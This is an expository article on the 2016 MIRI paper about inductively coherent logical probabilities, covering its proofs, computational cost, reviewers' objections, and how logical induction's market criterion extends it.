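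Once both φ_n and "not φ_n" have come up, exactly one of them is in Φ. They can't both be in Φ, because together they have a short proof of contradiction. If neither were in Φ, Con_n must have rejected each sentence when its string came up. Adding sentences to a rejected set never makes it acceptable, so when the second string came up, Con_n would have rejected Φ with either sentence added. By the second rule, it would then have rejected Φ itself, which is impossible because the algorithm only keeps a Φ that Con_n accepts.

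The proof of Lemma 5, on partitions, uses Lemmas 1 and 2. For any three sequences that the partition condition covers, the sentences "exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is true" form a quickly computable sequence of theorems, so by Lemma 1 the nth of them is almost certainly in Φ at a late stage n. By Lemma 2, Φ almost certainly contains either φ_n or its negation, and the same goes for ψ_n and χ_n. If Φ contained two of the three sentences, or none, a short proof would derive a contradiction from these few sentences, and Con_n would have rejected Φ. So the probability that Φ contains exactly one of the three tends to 1, and so does the sum of their probabilities.

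For the program f, this means a late Φ almost always contains exactly one of "f(n) = 0", "f(n) = 1" and "f(n) outputs neither". Which one it contains depends on the random string. If Φ contains the first sentence for 30% of the possible random strings and the second for 60%, M*_n gives them the values 0.3 and 0.6. Their sum is right even when f runs far too long for Con_n to determine which sentence is true.

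The contradiction condition is Lemma 3, which the paper derives from the first two lemmas. It also follows directly from the algorithm, because any set that contains ⊥ is already contradictory, so Con_n never accepts it.

### Chains that turn true at different points

Lemma 4 handles the chain condition by dividing the possible theories T* into cases. Let g be a program that never halts, and suppose PA can't rule out any particular output for it. Let φ_n be the sentence "g outputs one of the numbers from 1 to n". Each φ_n implies the next. If T* contains "g outputs 5", then φ₁ to φ₄ are false in T* and all later sentences are true. In other theories, the sentences become true at a different point in the chain, or all of them are false.

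Every chain divides the possible theories in this way. For each point k at which the chain can turn true, one machine lists "not φ_n" for every n before k and φ_n for every n from k on. Another machine lists "not φ_n" for every n, in case the chain never turns true. For any T*, exactly one of these machines lists only sentences in T*.

Consider only the random strings that lead to a particular case. The machine for that case very likely comes up among the first strings, and Algorithm 1 accepts it because T* contains all the machine's outputs. From some stage on, Algorithm 2 makes the same decisions about those strings, so it accepts the machine too. At late stages, Φ almost certainly contains φ_n if the chain turns true at some k, and "not φ_n" if it never does.

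M*_n(φ_n) is the average of these conditional probabilities, weighted by the probability of each case. The weights do not change with n, and all but a tiny part of the total weight falls on finitely many cases, so the average converges. Its limit is the probability that the chain turns true at some point in T*. In the example, this is the chance that T* contains "g outputs m" for some particular number m. If the chain repeats one sentence φ forever, the same argument shows that M*_n(φ) converges to P*(φ), which is Lemma 6.

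### The cost of one probability

The exact computation of M*_n(φ) becomes enormous within the first few stages. Each input to Claims_n consists of 2ⁿ strings of 2ⁿ bits, or 4ⁿ bits, so there are 2^(4ⁿ) possible inputs. There are 16 at n = 1, 65,536 at n = 2, and 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) at n = 3. At n = 40, the stage where a 20-bit program could be relied on to name φ_n, a single input has about 1.2 × 10²⁴ bits.

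Open Philanthropy compiled *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) while deciding whether to fund MIRI. In it, one outside reviewer judged that the theorems "seem correct" and put the running time at double-exponential in n. The number of inputs grows at that rate, but the consistency checks may take longer. With an alphabet of a symbols, there are roughly a^(2ⁿ) strings of length 2ⁿ, and the number of sets of sentences up to that length can be about 2^(a^(2ⁿ)). A program that applied the second rule of Con_n by listing all the rejected sets could therefore need triple-exponential time. A cleverer check might avoid the list, but Garrabrant and colleagues do not give one.

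Sampling would avoid averaging over all inputs. Running Claims_n on 10,000 random inputs would usually estimate M*_n(φ) to within 0.01. Demski's 2012 approximation works similarly. It builds one random theory after another, counts how many contain φ and how many contain "not φ", and spends longer looking for contradictions each time. But every run of Claims_n would still need the consistency checks. The estimates would also vary between sets of runs, whereas an approximation scheme has to give a fixed number for each n and φ.

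## Three disputes: the choice of conditions, finite time, and frequencies

An algorithm can meet the three conditions, but that doesn't show they are worth meeting. Two outside experts and one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers reviewed the paper anonymously. They doubted the value of the results, as Soares had predicted when he gave a 60% chance that the outside experts' verdict would be "meh". None of the reviewers reported a mathematical error, and the adviser thought the paper better written than most. Soares published a reply in September 2016.

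### Why these three conditions

The first outside reviewer agreed that the probability of a fixed sentence should converge. But the chain condition also covers sequences in which each sentence implies the next, and the reviewer asked why anyone should care about those. The reviewer did not see how following such a rule would help real decision makers with limited computing power. The paper contains little that answers this objection, since Garrabrant and colleagues use the general form of the condition only to prove Theorem 4, on mutually exclusive sentences.

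In September 2016, *Logical Induction* gave a better answer, with a single criterion instead of a list of conditions. It treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and anyone can buy or sell it on day n at the price P_n(φ). Meanwhile, a slow process publishes the theorems of T one by one. A trader is a polynomial-time strategy for buying and selling. It exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed sum while its possible gains grow without bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no trader can exploit.

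If P_n(φ_n) fails to converge along a chain, it must keep swinging between two levels, say 70 cents and 30 cents. A trader can sell a share of φ_n at 70 cents and buy a share of a later sentence φ_m at 30 cents, which leaves it 40 cents ahead. If φ_n is true, the trader owes a dollar, but φ_m is then also true and pays a dollar. The trader waits for a proof that φ_n implies φ_m before repeating the trade, so it never has much at risk, and its profits grow without limit. Anyone who acts on probabilities therefore has a reason to care about convergence along chains.

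All of inductive coherence follows from the new criterion. The derivation uses four theorems about logical inductors:

- Provability induction: along a quickly computable sequence, the prices of theorems tend to 1 and those of refutable sentences tend to 0. Applied to ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, …, this gives the contradiction condition.
- Exclusive-exhaustive relationships: if exactly one sentence in each group is true, the group's prices sum to nearly 1. With groups of three, this is the partition condition.
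- Limit coherence: the price of each fixed sentence converges, and the limits P_∞(φ) form a coherent distribution.
- Preemptive learning: today's prices do not keep falling short of, or exceeding, all the later prices of the same sentences.

The last two give the chain condition. For each n, let h_n be the least upper bound of φ_n's prices from day n on, and let l_n be their greatest lower bound. Preemptive learning states that

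lim inf P_n(φ_n) = lim inf h_n and lim sup P_n(φ_n) = lim sup l_n,

where lim inf and lim sup are the lowest and highest values that a sequence keeps coming back to or close to. In a chain, coherence means that P_∞(φ_n) never falls as n grows, so it converges to some number p. Since P_∞(φ_n) lies between l_n and h_n, the lim inf of h_n is at least p and the lim sup of l_n is at most p. The lim inf of P_n(φ_n) is therefore at least p and its lim sup at most p, so P_n(φ_n) converges to p.

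The second outside reviewer wanted natural examples in which the algorithm gives sensible probabilities and earlier constructions do not. Soares agreed that the lack of them was a weakness. His example was that P* assigns positive probability to all the axioms of PA at once. This is a fact about the limit, and the reviewer wanted to know what advantage the stronger definition has in finite time.

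Two more of the first reviewer's objections stand. The conditions don't ensure that the limiting probability of an undecidable sentence is useful, and there is no obvious place for prior beliefs. For M*, both problems reduce to the choice of the universal machine U, which sets the weight of every program. Garrabrant and his co-authors give no guidance on choosing U.

### What a finite stage can promise

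Both outside reviewers objected to the running time. The first guessed that any scheme of this kind would be about as slow as M*, which takes at least double-exponential time to compute exactly. The earlier diagonal argument shows only that polynomial time is not enough. The second expected the proof search to grow too large before it produced any reasonable probabilities. Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. It had started from Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that weighs every program that could have produced the data and that no computer can carry out. Compared with that, he wrote, "doubly exponential" mainly means "computable".

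The first reviewer had a more basic worry. Someone who has to decide soon would use M_n(φ) for a small n, with no assurance that it is near its limit. The reviewer strongly suspected that no program can decide whether it is, for any given margin of error. This is correct for every margin ε up to 1/2. (For margins above 1 the question is trivial, because two probabilities never differ by more than 1.)

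To prove it, let M be any scheme whose limits P(φ) are coherent with respect to PA. Suppose that a program could decide, for every n and φ, whether M_n(φ) differs from P(φ) by less than ε. We could then put the following procedure to work on any sentence φ:

1. Try n = 1, 2, 3, … until the program reports that M_n(φ) is within ε of its limit. The search ends because M_n(φ) converges.
2. Answer "yes" if this M_n(φ) is above 1/2, and "no" otherwise.

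If φ is a theorem, its limit is 1 and the estimate is less than 1/2 away from it, so the answer is "yes". If φ is refutable, the answer is "no". An undecidable sentence gets one answer or the other.

No such procedure can exist, by the same reasoning as for the program d earlier. Let e be a program that applies the procedure to the sentence "e outputs 0", then outputs 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". Since e halts, PA proves or refutes the sentence, and the procedure's answer is wrong in both cases.

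The procedure needs only one stage for each sentence φ at which the estimate is within ε, so the argument also rules out a program that computes such a stage from φ. Even if the decision maker is willing to wait as long as a program specifies, she has no guarantee that the estimate will be within ε.

Logical inductors have the same limitation, because their limits are coherent too. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and his co-authors concede that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently, that its convergence bounds are poor and that it is "ultimately impractical". The first reviewer compared the 2016 paper with 1960s research on language learning, in which a learner only has to be right eventually. Computer scientists have largely moved on to Leslie Valiant's "probably approximately correct" learning, which requires a small error with high probability after a limited number of examples.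 The argument above rules out a similar guarantee here, as long as "error" means distance from a coherent limit.

One way out is to give up coherence with PA at the start. A later forum post, *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, explains that the modified Demski prior runs into trouble because a randomly drawn machine may output φ after any given deadline. The post proposes machines that accept or reject a given list of sentences within a known time. The random process should then almost certainly settle on φ or its negation by a deadline one can calculate, so its probabilities can be approximated in a predictable amount of time. The process is meant to learn the constraints of logic by updating on theorems, but the post offers only informal arguments that it does, and an addendum reports a problem with one of them.

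Open Philanthropy's adviser pointed out that an inductively coherent system may be certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct this with more computing. The conditions even allow a scheme that assigns every sentence a probability of 0 or 1. One such scheme uses the procedure Claims_n from the existence proof, but replaces the random strings with the first 2ⁿ finite bit strings in order of length, each padded with zeros. M_n(φ) is then 1 if the resulting set contains φ, and 0 otherwise.

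Every program now has a fixed place in the list. From some stage on, the procedure decides correctly about all the strings up to that place, so it accepts any machine that lists theorems. The programs that name φ_n and "not φ_n" have length of order log n, so at late stages both are in the list and exactly one of the two sentences gets in. The rest of the existence proof is the same, except that "from some stage on" replaces "almost certainly". The scheme is inductively coherent, yet at every stage it gives every sentence probability 0 or 1. For the slow program f, it gives one of the three possibilities for f(n) probability 1 and the other two probability 0.

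This scheme is not a logical inductor, because it gives C, "PA is consistent", a limit of 0 or 1, whereas a logical inductor gives every sentence that T can neither prove nor refute a limit strictly between 0 and 1. Inductive coherence is therefore strictly weaker than the 2016 market criterion. But a logical inductor's probabilities may still be badly overconfident at any particular stage.

The adviser doubted that any of this mattered for AI safety, because a system that misses a pattern can still be safe if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims it gives a probability of 70% are true. The adviser expected dangerous reasoning to come from subtle faults in systems with limited computing power, and gave an example from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Q-learning, a popular algorithm, systematically overestimates how good its situation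 is, and a variant called double Q-learning corrects this. The adviser considered that work a model of good research in the area. The adviser rated the paper between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual", but thought it very possible that this rating misjudged the result.

Soares agreed that work like double Q-learning was worthwhile but expected other researchers to do it without MIRI. He thought the disagreement arose because he was more pessimistic about making powerful systems safe without a principled understanding of how they reason, and more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of system people build. The paper's theorems can't show whether he was right on either point.

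### How often similar sentences are true

Someone who can't compute the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π and knows nothing else about it should give a probability of 10% that it is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this example and admit they have no reason to expect an inductively coherent scheme to give that answer. By Theorem 3, the probabilities of the ten possible values of the nth digit must sum to nearly 1 at stage n, but the conditions don't determine how that total is divided among them. For example, the scheme that gives every statement a probability of 0 or 1 puts all the weight on one digit each time.

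Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues had studied this kind of problem in their paper on the Benford test. The test uses a sequence of numbers that soon become too large to compute: 27, then 3²⁷ (about 7.6 trillion), then a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, and so on. Many collections of numbers follow Benford's law, under which about 30.1% of the numbers start with a 1, and this sequence should too. An algorithm passes if its probability that the nth number starts with a 1 converges to this frequency, log₁₀ 2, as n grows. The test assumes that no quick method predicts these digits better.

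*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, treats a more general problem, in which all programs run side by side and each result is announced as it arrives. A forecaster has to predict the results of the slow programs from those of the fast ones, and may make many more predictions before it learns whether its first was right.

The usual method of giving more weight to forecasters with better records does not work because of the delays. Suppose that a single coin toss determines the answers to a long run of questions, and nobody sees any of the answers until the run is over. The right forecast for every question is one half. But if the coin lands heads, a forecaster who always says 1 gets every question right and earns an enormous score from one lucky guess. The paper's algorithm avoids this by scoring forecasters on sparse,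 independent subsequences of their predictions. If one of its forecasters makes the best possible forecasts on a subsequence, the algorithm converges to those forecasts on that subsequence, but the bounds on how long this takes are very weak.

When MIRI announced the two papers in April 2016, it said that neither method seemed to help with the other's problem and that the two appeared "quite difficult to reconcile". Demski had found one source of the difficulty in 2015. His argument, restated in *Modified Demski Prior Problem*, concerns a sequence of sentences whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin, with 30% of them true. Suppose the modified Demski prior adds each result as an axiom and discards the machines that contradict it.

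A machine that guesses at random with the right frequencies has about a 3 × 10⁻²⁷ chance of matching the first 100 results. None of those results can contradict machines that output nothing about the first 100 sentences and then guess the 101st. Specifying such machines takes only the bits needed to specify the number 101, so their weight is around one in ten thousand, apart from constant factors. They have learned nothing from the results, but they outweigh the good predictors by more than twenty orders of magnitude, and the gap widens with every result.

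Demski presented this argument as an incomplete sketch, because he could not rule out that machines that guess on some of the sentences would keep the prior from failing. He then found that the argument fails if one updates on the results by Bayes' rule instead of adding them as axioms. If a machine skips the first 100 sentences, other machines have to fill them in and match the results, so skipping them is no longer an advantage.

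That correction doesn't directly help with π, whose digits already follow from the axioms. On 4 December 2015, Demski posted *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior*, which makes two informal conjectures. The first is that natural approximations of the prior fail on such sequences because they reward silence. The second is that the prior would succeed if it made Bayesian updates on what PA proves instead of accepting PA's axioms outright. He gave no proof of either, so whether M* itself gives 10% to late digits of π was still unsettled.

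Soares recounts that attempts to combine the advantages of the two 2016 papers led to logical induction. Logical inductors give late digits of π the right probabilities for the same reason they respect chains and partitions. If the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed near 15 cents, a trader could sell one share for each n and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, earning 5 cents per share on average. Yuan explains that the price must approach 10 cents to prevent this. The result depends on the digits being as hard to predict as they seem, since a trader who could predict them quickly would force the prices to reflect those predictions.

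The algorithm that finds such prices simulates all the traders and combines them into one, giving each a weight. According to a comment by Oscar Cunningham on Yuan's post, the traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees prices at which the combined trader places no bets, and the algorithm uses those. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined one could too.

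The market criterion also covers patterns between strict logical relations and plain frequencies. Inductive coherence brings the probabilities of paired sentences together if T proves every pair equivalent. In a reply on the same page, Benson-Tilsen considers two quickly computable sequences whose nth sentences are hard to decide but usually have the same truth value. A logical inductor learns to give the nth sentences similar probabilities, except where it can predict that they differ.
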